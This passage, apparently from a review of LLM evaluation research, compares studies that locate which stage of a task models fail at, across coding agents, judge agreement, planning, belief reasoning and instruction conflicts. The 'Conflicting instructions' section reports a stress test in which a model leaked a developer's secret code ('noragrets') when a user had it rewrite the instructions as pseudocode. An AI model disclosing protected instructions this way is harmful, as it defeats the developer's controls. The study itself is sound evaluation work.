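| Label | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Search recall below 0.5 | The agent didn't open enough of the right files |
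| Read | Read recall below 0.5 | It opened the files but didn't look at the right functions |
| Edit target | Edit recall below 0.5 | It read the right functions but edited something else |
| Edit quality | All three at least 0.5 | It edited the right functions, but the tests still failed |

Kim and colleagues applied the rule to 16,758 attempts by seven models, using three agent programs and two benchmarks. The next table gives the results for one program, SWE-Agent. The first four columns of figures are shares of each model's failures on SWE-bench Verified. The last column gives the edit-quality share on PolyBench Verified, which has problems in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

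| Model | Search | Read | Edit target | Edit quality | Edit quality on PolyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.7% | 4.3% | 20.9% | 68.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.6% | 8.0% | 14.2% | 69.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 13.4% | 66.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 11.7% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 66.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.7% | 7.2% | 10.4% | 64.7% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.7% | 9.4% | 27.3% | 37.6% | 12.4% |
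| Qwen3-8B | 41.1% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 45.5% | 0.0% |

The first five models solved 45% to 66% of the SWE-bench problems. In 64.7% to 69.1% of their failures, the agent edited the right functions but still produced a wrong patch. Kim and colleagues conclude that localisation errors alone can't explain why capable models fail.

This conclusion holds less well on PolyBench. With the same models, agent program and rule, only 21% to 33% of the capable models' failures there were edit-quality failures. GPT-5's most common problem was not reading the right functions, at 41.3%. The developers' fixes are hardly larger on PolyBench, averaging 2.4 functions against 2.1 on SWE-bench. Kim and colleagues suggest that finding code is harder in projects that use several languages. Memorisation of SWE-bench fixes may also contribute, since a model that has memorised a fix can locate the relevant code without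 searching for it.

The mix of failure labels also depends on the agent program. When Qwen3-Coder-480B was run on SWE-bench with LiveSWEAgent, which gives the model only a command line, instead of SWE-Agent, its read failures rose from 10.7% to 40.3% and its edit-quality failures fell from 66.8% to 39.5%. Some of this change may come from how the attempts are recorded. SWE-Agent has a separate tool for viewing files, so its record lists what the model looked at, but for LiveSWEAgent the rule relies on commands such as `cat` and `sed` to identify this.

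### How much the threshold and the reference matter

A typical fix changes only one or two functions, so recall can take very few values. If a fix changes two functions and the agent edits one of them, edit recall is 0.5, which just meets the threshold for an edit-quality failure. Raising the threshold to 0.7 moves such attempts to an earlier stage. For GPT-5, this lowers the share of failures labelled edit quality from 68.1% to 55.8% and raises the share labelled search from 6.7% to 18.4%. Edit quality remains the most common label for all five capable models at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, accounting for 53% to 72% of their failures.

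The results are much more sensitive to which code counts as relevant. When Kim and colleagues added the functions that call the fixed ones or are called by them, along with the files that contain them, the set of files became almost 12 times as large and nearly every failure was labelled a search failure. They prefer the narrow set because agents rarely open all of the extra files, even when they solve the problem. That is a good reason, but the narrow set may leave out code that an agent needs to read but doesn't have to change.

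An agent can also solve a problem by changing different code than the developers did. Kim and colleagues found that 8.6% of successful attempts had an edit recall below 0.8. Among the capable models' failed attempts, 41% to 47% fell below a threshold of 0.7 at the search, read or edit-target stage. These figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that missing the developers' locations is associated with failure.

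An experiment with GPT-5 gives some idea of how many failures better localisation could prevent. Whenever the model opened a file that the developers had changed, the agent program told it that the file was relevant. With this help, GPT-5 solved a net 23 more of the 500 problems (4.6 percentage points). This gain equals about 14% of its original failures, the same proportion as in *Loc2Repair*, which gave models a list of the correct files. GPT-5 had already opened at least one of the correct files on 490 of the 500 problems.

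### What an edit-quality failure can be

"Edit quality" is the category for failures that the first three conditions don't catch. Kim and colleagues sorted 914 of these failures, from SWE-Agent on SWE-bench, with a second rule that compares the agent's edits with the developers' fix.

The largest group, at 39.7%, is called coherence collapse, in which the agent reaches the right code but then fails to fix it. In 266 cases, the agent edited the right file at least three times without getting close to the fix. In another 97, it wrote something close to the fix at some point, but its final patch was wrong.

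In five of those 97, one of the agent's intermediate edits matched the developers' fix except for spacing. Kim and colleagues ran the benchmark's tests on these five edits, and all of them passed. The agents could evidently find the code and write the fix, and they failed because they kept editing. Neither the end-to-end score nor a set of isolated probes would reveal this kind of failure. It is rare in its pure form, occurring in five cases out of 914.

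Other edit-quality failures don't fit the label's description. The rule counts every function the agent edited during the attempt, even if the edit isn't in the final patch. In one example, GPT-5 had to fix how a web framework interprets two-digit years. It attempted four edits to the right file, two of which failed, and then submitted a change to an unrelated file. The attempt still counts as an edit-quality failure. The second rule also put 161 failures under "wrong function in file" and 16 under a heading for agents that never edited the right file. Together these are 19% of the edit-quality category, which is supposed to contain only attempts that edited the right functions. "Wrong function in file" is the second rule's default when nothing else fits, so those 161 labels are weak evidence. Even so, the share of failures whose final patch changed the right functions is probably lower than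 64.7% to 69.1%.

Some patches labelled as edit-quality failures may be valid, because OpenAI found overly narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified. An agent that fixes the right function correctly but chooses a different name from the one in the tests gets this label.

### Changes that span dozens of files

Localisation was the larger problem in a study of much bigger tasks. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents design proposals for large software systems such as the Python interpreter and Kubernetes. The proposals average about 5,000 words, and the developers' own implementations changed an average of 65 files, compared with 1.4 on SWE-bench Verified. The team tested 28 combinations of model and agent program on 100 tasks, and the best ones solved 14.

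Their labelling method allows a failure to have several causes. It looks for 24 kinds of fault, grouped into seven phases. Fixed rules detect 18 of them, for example by checking whether the agent ran any tests after its last edit. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, looks for the other six, which concern misunderstanding the proposal or planning badly. The judge doesn't see the developers' version or learn whether the attempt passed. Each failure then counts as one unit, which the method divides among the faults it found:

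$$w_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j},$$

where $c_i$ is 1 for a fault detected with high confidence and 0.6 for medium confidence. A failure with a high-confidence localisation fault and a medium-confidence editing fault adds 0.625 to localisation and 0.375 to editing.

On average, localisation received 30.9 units per agent and editing 25.3. Almost all of the localisation units came from one fault, in which the agent changed some of the files that the developers changed but missed others. When the developers changed dozens of files, nearly any unfinished attempt will have this fault, whether the agent failed to find the remaining files or stopped early. Peng and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by counting a file that the agent read but didn't change as an editing fault.

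The same attempt can get different labels in the two studies. Suppose a correct fix changes one function in each of two files. The agent reads both functions but edits only one, and gets that edit wrong. Kim and colleagues would call this an edit-quality failure because the agent edited half of the right functions. Peng and colleagues would count at least part of it as a localisation failure because the agent changed only one of the two files. These different definitions account for some of the difference in results.

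That doesn't explain all of it. Peng and colleagues also measured recall, and all but one agent changed, on average, only 21% to 53% of the existing functions that the developers changed. Most of these averages are below 50%, so the SWE-bench rule would probably have given many attempts an early label too.

Peng and colleagues found that giving three agents a list of the files in the developers' solution and a specification of its interfaces helped considerably.

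| Agent | Tasks solved from the proposal | Tasks solved with files and interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 14 | 34 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 25 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1 | 17 |

Each agent had only one attempt per task, but gains of 16 to 22 tasks are too large to be due to luck. Better localisation can't explain all of the gains, because the specification also gives the new functions' names and the inputs they should accept. Even with this help, at least 66 of the 100 tasks remained unsolved.

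Because each failure is divided into shares, detecting fewer faults in one phase gives the other phases more units, even if the agent did nothing different there. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved no tasks with either Claude Code or Codex. It had 27.8 units for localisation with Claude Code and 39.9 with Codex, while its units for understanding and planning fell from 21.7 to 8.4. It may have understood the proposals better with Codex, but the difference could also come from what each program writes in its record. The judge is told to be less confident when a record hides the model's reasoning, and the method discards low-confidence faults.

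### Whether failures change as models improve

*3DCodeEdit* (2026) uses stage labels to compare a wide range of models, including several released in autumn 2026. Each model receives a program that builds an object in Blender, a 3D design tool, and an instruction, such as to turn an armchair into a rocking chair. It returns the edited program in a single response, without seeing the object. A second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, then checks images of the result against a list of requirements.

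Each failure is labelled with the first stage where the edit departs from the instruction. Fixed rules use the error messages to classify programs that crash. Gemini 3.8 Flash labels the rest after comparing the instruction, both programs and the images. In one geometry failure, a model asked to open a fridge door produced a door that floated free of the fridge. The code ran and changed the right part but built the wrong shape.

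The table groups 76 configurations (44 models, some at several levels of reasoning effort) by how many of 312 tasks they passed. The last column estimates the share of all tasks in which geometry failed, by multiplying geometry's share of failures by the group's average failure rate.

| Pass rate | Misread instruction | Misunderstood program | Faulty code | Wrong geometry | Wrong geometry, share of all tasks |
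|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 11% | 34% | 37% | 18% | 16% |
| 20–40% | 11% | 29% | 23% | 37% | 26% |
| 40–55% | 10% | 24% | 22% | 42% | 22% |
| 55% or more | 7% | 27% | 23% | 39% | 13% |

*3DCodeEdit* concludes that failures shift from comprehension and coding to "geometric foresight" as models improve. Geometry does make up a larger share of the strongest models' failures, because the other kinds have become much rarer. But these models get the geometry wrong on about 13% of tasks, slightly less often than the weakest models (last column). The increase in the second group is probably due to masking. Geometric mistakes can't be seen when a program crashes, so more of them show up in models that write working code.

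The averages also hide large differences between strong models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both passed 67.6% of the tasks, but geometry accounted for 18% of Astra's failures and 50% of Opus's, while faulty code accounted for 31% of Astra's and 5% of Opus's. Crash counts, which don't depend on a judge's opinion, support the difference in faulty code, with 26 of Astra's programs crashing and only two of Opus's.

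If models fail because they can't foresee the shape, showing it to them should help. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of the tasks in one attempt, 71.5% when it could reread and revise its code, and 76.0% when it could also see images of the result. It passed 85.6% when a separate model described how the images differed from the request. These gains fit the explanation, but images and descriptions also expose mistakes from other stages, such as a misread instruction.

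Two of the stages are hard to tell apart. A failure counts as misunderstanding the program if a setting elsewhere in the program distorts the edit, and as wrong geometry if a setting changes the shape in an unintended way. Many failures presumably fit both descriptions, but the labelling model has to assign just one.

### Whether the labels conflict with the localisation probes

In Lin and colleagues' 2025 tests, most small models almost always failed CodeReviewQA's localisation probe, and the best large ones passed it about three quarters of the time. Kim and colleagues found that capable models usually reach the right code on SWE-bench. The two studies measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

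The probe requires the exact lines to change, while the rule for agents requires only that the agent edit the right function. If an agent changes line 2 of a function when it should have changed line 4, that counts as an edit-quality failure under the rule, even though it is the kind of mistake the probe tests for. Some of the edit-quality failures could therefore be localisation failures by Lin and colleagues' definition.

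Unlike a model taking the probe, an agent has to search a whole project, which is much harder than choosing among a few lines. But the agent can search for a name, run the tests and try again, and it never has to state a line number. The model taking the probe has to give the right letter immediately, under all 24 orderings of the options.

The choice of models also matters, since GPT-5 is newer and stronger than the open models that Lin and colleagues tested. Qwen3-8B was the weakest model among the agents, and 41.1% of its failures were search failures, six times GPT-5's share. That fits the probe results, where scores rose steeply with model size.

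Newer models haven't solved localisation in general, since even Opus 5 missed many of the files in the large systems that Peng and colleagues used. A direct comparison would require running both tests with the same models and tasks, and the labels for whole attempts would have to record which lines the model changed.

### Whether different judges choose the same label

The studies so far assume that a label means the same thing whoever applies it. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, tested this for school mathematics problems in 11 languages. Twelve models made 2,316 attempts, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged each one, looking for evidence of several kinds of failure. Two of them matter most here:

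- In **compositional collapse**, the model notices a required part of the problem and then drops or misuses it.
- In **reasoning drift**, the early steps are right, but a later step introduces an error that carries through to the answer.

Suppose a problem says that a tank fills faster after the first hour. A model mentions the change, calculates the first hour correctly, and then uses the old rate for the remaining time. This failure fits the descriptions of both collapse and drift. The judge found evidence for more than one category in 50.1% of the 1,546 failures, and nearly all of these combined collapse and drift.

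A program gave each failure a single label by testing the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Beesetty tried all six orders that could affect the result. Collapse accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures, depending on the order, and was the most common category in three of them. Swapping collapse and drift changed the most common category for 11 of the 12 models. A finding that most failures are collapses would therefore depend largely on the order of the tests.

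Beesetty then had native speakers of the 11 languages judge 179 of the attempts and measured their agreement with the model by Cohen's kappa. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.93 on whether the answer was correct, but only 0.09 on whether the failure was a collapse. The collapse figure is based on the 142 attempts that the native speakers judged incorrect.

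| | Model says collapse | Model says no collapse |
|---|---|---|
| **Person says collapse** | 38 | 14 |
| **Person says no collapse** | 56 | 34 |

The model and the human judges agreed on whether the label applied in 72 of the 142 attempts, or 50.7%. The model applied it to 66.2% of the attempts and the humans to 36.6%, so they would have agreed on 45.7% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.507 − 0.457)/(1 − 0.457), or about 0.09.

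### Better instructions for the judge

To test whether the score was this low because the category is too vague for anyone to apply, Beesetty had a second group of native speakers judge the same 142 attempts. On the 121 where they gave a definite answer, the two groups agreed with a kappa of 0.66, so people could apply the category fairly consistently.

The model's labels disagreed with people's mostly because of its instructions. Under its original prompt, the model had to look for evidence of every category in every attempt, and the definition of collapse included cases where the model under test had invented parts of a problem. The people had a narrower definition, an example and one yes-or-no question. When Claude Sonnet 5 received the people's instructions word for word, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 with the original prompt to 0.64 on the same attempts. Its agreement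 with the first group was 0.54.

This is encouraging for judge models, but the people and the model all saw the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading of the category. The figures also leave out attempts that any rater marked as unclear, and the revised judge marked 26 of the 142 that way. Beesetty studied one category on eight types of mathematics problem, so the numbers don't apply to coding agents, but the same method of checking can be used for them.

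The comparison with people also exposed a fault in the benchmark. One problem asks what percentage of some puppies have spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the words saying that one owner's puppies were spotted, so models that answered 11% instead of the benchmark's 89% had reasoned correctly. The original judge still labelled 27 of the 32 attempts at these two versions as collapses, while the two groups of people labelled four and eight. Beesetty recommends tracing any one-sided disagreement between judges to particular items before attributing it to the models.

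### How the coding labels hold up

Some of the researchers who studied coding agents ran similar checks. In *3DCodeEdit*, kappa between the labelling model and one of the paper's authors was 0.71 for the stage of failure, on a sample of 150 failures. For the types of edit-quality failure, a second member of Kim and colleagues' team labelled 100 cases without seeing the rule's answers. Kappa between this person and the rule was 0.80 for three broad groups and 0.68 for the full set of categories. In all ten disagreements about the broad groups, the person labelled the case a coherence collapse and the rule gave it a different label, so the rule may understate how common coherence collapse is.

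These values are respectable, but in both cases the person was on the team that designed the study and probably shared its understanding of the categories. Using an outsider who had only the written definitions would be a harder test.

A fixed rule assigns the four stage labels for coding agents, so two people running it will always get the same labels, even if those labels are wrong. The rule's tests run in an order that is easier to defend than the one in the mathematics study, since an agent normally has to find a function before it can edit it. The order of the tests matters less than the threshold, the definition of relevant code, and whether to count edits that the agent later removed.

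Peng and colleagues avoid the problem of order by letting a failure have several causes, but their totals depend on how many faults the method can detect in each phase. If an attempt has one localisation fault and two verification faults, all with high confidence, the method attributes two thirds of the failure to verification. It counts running no tests as a verification fault, though this doesn't make a patch wrong. To judge how much such a fault matters, they would need to know how often it also occurs in successful attempts.

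## Which stages fail in tasks other than coding?

Evaluators have also split non-coding tasks into stages, including answering questions that need several facts, following spatial descriptions, planning, working out what people believe, and handling conflicting instructions. Most of these studies report a weak stage, but the stage differs between studies. Changing the question format or dividing the task differently can also change which stage looks weakest.

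### Questions that need several facts

Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, built a benchmark of 967 questions that each take four steps, or hops. Ten trained students spent about 300 hours checking and correcting them. One question asks for a political party in the home country of the author of *Candida*, and breaks down like this:

1. Who wrote *Candida*? Bernard Shaw.
2. What is Shaw's country of citizenship? Ireland.
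3. How many different three-person committees can seven candidates form? 35.
4. Which Irish party was founded 35 years before 1968? Fine Gael.

Each step is a multiple-choice question with four options, and the prompt supplies the correct answers to earlier steps, so these are isolated probes. The table shows the accuracy of three models when they answered directly and when they reasoned first.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole question |
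|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 85.6% | 87.0% | 84.8% | 66.1% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 93.8% | 95.7% | 92.7% | 79.6% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 90.6% | 88.3% | 87.5% | 68.5% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 93.6% | 95.9% | 93.4% | 80.1% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct | 89.4% | 87.4% | 86.0% | 66.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 94.4% | 96.3% | 91.7% | 78.4% | 72.6% |

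Gu and colleagues call this a later-hop bottleneck and attribute it to the difficulty of combining several facts. But accuracy hardly changes over the first three steps and drops only at the last one, where the model already has the earlier answers. The last question may be harder than the others. In the example, step 4 requires the model to do a subtraction and then recall when a party was founded, while step 1 requires it to recall a single fact.

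The way Gu and colleagues chose questions may also have made the last step harder. They discarded any machine-written question that at least two of four small models got right. They report the effect of this filter only for a separate training set. If they also applied the filter to the 967 questions, it would have favoured those with a hard last step, because the last step has the same answer and options as the whole question.

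Error propagation adds fairly little. When models answered directly, their average error rate on the last step was 33.0% using their own earlier answers and 28.3% using the correct ones. The answer options may have limited this effect. In the example, all four options are parties in Ireland, so a model that got Shaw's nationality wrong could still pick the right one.

In the same study, the more of a question's four steps a model had missed, the less it gained from reasoning before answering. Reasoning raised accuracy on the whole question by 21.9 percentage points on average when the model had answered all four steps correctly, but lowered it by 0.7 points when the model had missed three. Gu and colleagues call this a knowledge floor, meaning that reasoning can't replace missing facts. That is plausible, but a model can miss a step without lacking a fact, since every question includes at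 least one step of mathematics.

Even when models got all four steps right, they answered the whole question correctly only about 60% of the time if they didn't reason first. This composition gap is similar to the one in mathematics and is much smaller when the models can write out their reasoning.

### Following a spatial description

*DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can combine statements such as "A is to the left of B" to work out where one thing is relative to another. There are eight possible answers, such as "left" or "upper-left".

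Despite its name, the benchmark mostly varies the story's properties instead of dividing the task into stages. McPheat and colleagues changed the number of statements a model has to combine, shuffled the statements, added irrelevant ones, and replaced the names or the words for directions. The table shows the effects of story length and of invented direction words, which the prompt introduced through examples.

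| Statements to combine | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, invented words | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 37% | 99% | 51% |
| 2 | 60% | 14% | 83% | 38% |
| 5 | 29% | 14% | 65% | 34% |
| 10 | 21% | 10% | 52% | 26% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled longer stories, but their accuracy dropped sharply at 50 statements and approached chance at 100. Renaming the things in the story had little effect on GPT-4o or o4-mini.

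GPT-4o's accuracy falls from 99% on questions with one statement to 60% on questions with two. This drop may not be another composition gap, because one-statement questions don't require the model to combine directions, which is the main skill that the longer questions need.

One experiment separates reading the story from working out the answer. The model translates the story into logical facts, and a program called a solver works out the answer from them. With ten statements, GPT-4o was right about 90% of the time this way, compared with 21% when it answered by itself. It could evidently read most of these stories, so its main difficulty was working out the answer.

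Translation also becomes a problem in longer stories. With the solver, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to about 80% at 20 statements, 60% at 50 and 20% at 100. If it had a 99% chance of translating each statement correctly, independent of the others, the product model would give 82%, 61% and 37%. A small, steady error rate could therefore explain most of the decline up to 50 statements. Some of the errors were trivial, such as leaving out the symbol that ends a line of logic, which stops the solver from running.

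### Planning

A planning problem has a starting situation, a goal, and a set of actions with rules about when each is possible and what it changes. For example, a ferry has to move cars between islands but can carry only one at a time. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) separately tests seven judgements that a planner has to make, using yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from 13 kinds of planning problem.

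In a test of 22 language models and OpenAI's o1 reasoning models, GPT-4o scored 90.0% on multiple-choice questions about the effects of an action, but only 53.9% on whether a plan works and 52.5% on whether an action could ever become possible. With the same prompts, o1-preview scored 85.0% on whether an action could ever become possible, but still only 63.1% on whether a plan works.

A real planner has no list of options to choose from. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) therefore rewrites the questions so that models must produce the answers themselves, and adds an eighth task, choosing the next action. Programs check the answers against the rules of each problem. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the formats on 11 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. The table shows average accuracy on six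 of the judgements.

| Judgement | What the model has to work out | Multiple choice | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | What an action changes | 83.4% | 46.0% |
| Applicability | Which actions are possible now | 78.8% | 15.5% |
| Landmarks | Which facts must become true in every successful plan | 76.9% | 24.5% |
| Reachability | Which facts could ever become true | 72.1% | 29.1% |
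| Action reachability | Which actions could ever become possible | 65.6% | 2.9% |
| Validation | Whether, or where, a plan fails | 49.2% | 45.5% |

Validation is the weakest judgement in multiple choice but nearly the strongest in written answers, while applicability drops from second best in multiple choice to second worst in written answers. A developer would therefore draw very different conclusions about what to fix from each format.

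Besides offering options, the multiple-choice questions set different tasks from the written ones. For validation, the model must choose whether a plan is badly formed, contains an impossible action, misses the goal, or works. In the written version it must find only the first impossible action, so the question already gives the kind of fault to look for. For applicability, the model picks one possible action in multiple choice but must list all of them in the written version. A partial list gets no credit, just as a single mistake loses all the credit under the every-ordering rule in CodeReviewQA.

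Huang and colleagues fitted several statistical models to the written answers. They preferred one that multiplies the probabilities of success for two abilities, as Whitely's model of analogies does. The first ability covers judging actions and their immediate effects. The second, which they call structural enumeration, covers working out what is possible anywhere in the problem. Larger language models were much better at the first but hardly better at the second.

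This two-ability model correctly predicted 86.1% of held-out results, only slightly more than the 84.7% for a one-ability model. The second ability may also partly reflect the written format. The three judgements that depend most on this ability concern landmarks and the two kinds of reachability, on which the language models scored 66% to 77% in multiple choice. Huang and colleagues also think the options help because a language model doesn't have to find an answer itself.

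Giving Qwen3.5-27B a complete, correct list of what was reachable raised its accuracy on reachability from 56.9% to 70.0%. A wrong list lowered it sharply, so the model was using the information. But accuracy on action reachability rose only from 6.9% to 10.0%, and accuracy on landmarks fell slightly from 53.8% to 52.3%, so not having the list can't be the whole problem for those two.

None of these tests shows which judgement causes a whole plan to fail, because they don't compare the judgements with plans for the same problems. A training experiment in the original ACPBench gives some indirect evidence that better judgements don't always lead to better plans. Kokel and colleagues trained a small Granite model on the separate judgements, which raised its average multiple-choice accuracy from about 20% to 93% on the kinds of problem used in training. Its score for writing whole plans rose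 from 24 to 44 on problems about stacking blocks, but only from 14 to 15 on problems about delivering packages, although the training covered both.

### What other people believe

Psychologists use the Sally-Anne test to see whether children understand that someone else can be wrong. Sally sees a marble in a box and leaves the room. Anne then moves the marble to a basket. To predict where Sally will look for it, a child has to recognise that Sally didn't see the move and therefore still believes the marble is in the box.

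*Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested the perception and belief stages separately on eight models. Its Percept-ToMi dataset contains 600 story-question pairs. In the perception stage, the model lists who perceived each sentence of the story. In the belief stage, it receives the correct list and answers the original question about what a character believes.

The models identified the right perceivers for 78.1% of sentences on average. Many did badly on the belief stage when a character held a false belief, even when given the correct list of perceivers. Jung and colleagues also removed every sentence that the character hadn't perceived. The table shows the results for stories with a false belief.

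| Model | Correct perceivers supplied | Unperceived sentences also removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.3% | 99.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 99.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38.4% | 98.7% |
| Llama-3 70B | 32.0% | 98.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.7% | 97.0% |

Jung and colleagues conclude that models are good at working out what people perceive but have trouble ignoring information that a character lacks. The large gains support the second claim. But removing the sentences also leaves the model little to infer at the belief stage, because it can report the last location given for the object. Removing them also lowered the accuracy of four of the five models on stories where the character's belief was true. GPT-4o's accuracy on these stories fell from 85.4% to 66.0%.

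The format of the help may have caused some of the failures. Llama-3 70B answered 80.3% of false-belief questions correctly with the ordinary story, but only 32.0% when the prompt listed the correct perceivers in JSON. The two tests may have used different samples of stories, but such a large drop suggests that the list itself lowered the model's accuracy.

The scores for the two stages also aren't comparable, because perception earns partial credit for each sentence, while a belief answer is either right or wrong. The difference is greater in a second dataset, based on conversations, where models correctly identified who perceived 92.6% of remarks. To pass the belief stage there, a model had to answer five types of question about the same information correctly, and GPT-4o did so in only 0.6% of false-belief cases.

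A newer study, *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), reached almost the opposite conclusion. In its method, a language model turns the story into a list of events. A program then checks whether each event is possible and updates a record of the situation, and the language model answers from that record. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on two benchmarks.

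| What GPT-4o receives | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| The story | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| A list of events | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| Events and a checked record of the situation | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| *People, for comparison* | 82.5% | 93.5% |

Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mainly test reading the story and tracking the situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved, by 21.5 points on MMToM-QA and 30.0 on MuMa-ToM, so the result isn't limited to GPT-4o.

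However, the program tracks more than physical events, because its record also lists who has seen each object and heard each remark. This is much of what a model needs to work out someone's beliefs. On MMToM-QA, most of GPT-4o's gain came from questions about people's goals, where its accuracy rose from 43.5% to 85.7%. On questions about beliefs, its accuracy was already 85.3% with the story alone and rose to 91.0% with the record. The evidence is stronger on MuMa-ToM, where accuracy on belief questions rose from 57.8% to 88.7%.

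Some of the disagreement with Jung and colleagues arises because researchers divide the stages differently. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) classifies the errors of reasoning models. If a model updates a character's belief after an event that the character didn't witness, the paper counts this as a state-tracking error. Jung and colleagues would count it as a failure of the belief stage if the model knew who had witnessed the event.

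### Conflicting instructions

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* studies cases in which a developer's instruction has priority over a later user message that conflicts with it. Unlike the other main studies, it labels whole attempts. A judge model decides whether each failure came from missing an instruction, resolving the conflict wrongly, or not following a correct decision.

The tests covered Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used 541 pairs of conflicting instructions about rules such as word counts and 1,860 pairs about safety. Each pair appeared with zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges between the two instructions.

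On the rules, Qwen mostly resolved the conflict wrongly when the instructions were adjacent. As the distance between them grew, it more often failed to identify the developer's instruction. On safety, Qwen mainly had trouble resolving the conflict, while Claude mainly had trouble following its own decision. In one safety example, a model noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the secret code "noragrets", but then revealed it while rewriting the developer's instructions as pseudocode for the user.

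A separate experiment shows how isolated probes could give different results. The developer told Gemma to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. Gemma obeyed the developer 61.7% of the time when one exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. But when asked only whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it was nearly always right, regardless of the number of exchanges. An isolated probe would therefore have found no weakness in detecting the conflict, even with eight exchanges, when every full attempt failed.

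The probe makes the task easier by telling the model to look for a conflict. The labels would miss cases where a model notices an instruction but doesn't mention it in its reasoning, and a judge model's labels can depend heavily on its prompt.

### Whether one stage is weak across tasks

The table compares the weaknesses that researchers report for the five kinds of task with other explanations for them.

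| Task | How the researchers tested the parts | Reported weakness | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several facts | Alone, with correct earlier answers | The last step | Harder last questions |
| Spatial descriptions | Whole task, with and without a solver | Combining many statements | Short questions that don't test combining |
| Planning | Alone | Validation in multiple choice; applicability, landmarks and both kinds of reachability in written answers | Different questions and scoring in each format |
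| Beliefs | Alone, with correct perceptions | Inferring false beliefs | Confusing help and stricter scoring |
| Conflicting instructions | Labels on whole attempts | Varies with the model, task and distance | Reasoning that leaves out what the model noticed |

Models aren't weak at the same stage in all five kinds of task. Differences between the tested models can't fully explain this, because researchers tested GPT-4o on every kind except conflicting instructions, and its weak points still differed. With reasoning, it scored 75.5% on the last step of the *Omanic* questions and 89% to 94% on the earlier steps. In multiple-choice planning, it had the most trouble with validation and action reachability, neither of which corresponds to a last step.

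Only some of these results fit the idea that models can find information but can't use it. It fits the last step in *Omanic*, the belief stage in Percept-ToMi and GPT-4o's trouble with spatial descriptions, but not Qwen's failures to identify a distant instruction or the gains on MuMa-ToM when a program tracked the situation. Even the results that fit are weak evidence for the idea, because late stages use the results of earlier ones, so a failure at almost any late stage would fit. Designers also tend to put simple lookups first and harder work last.

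A more consistent pattern is that models do worse when the prompt contains more material. Irrelevant statements lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on spatial descriptions, unrelated exchanges generally made models worse at obeying the developer, and removing sentences about events the character did not perceive nearly eliminated errors about false beliefs. This evidence is easier to interpret than a comparison between stages because the researchers changed the amount of material but kept the underlying question the same. The causes may still differ, since the extra sentences in a false-belief story include the object's real location, which a model can wrongly give as the answer, while the unrelated exchanges mainly put more distance between the two instructions.
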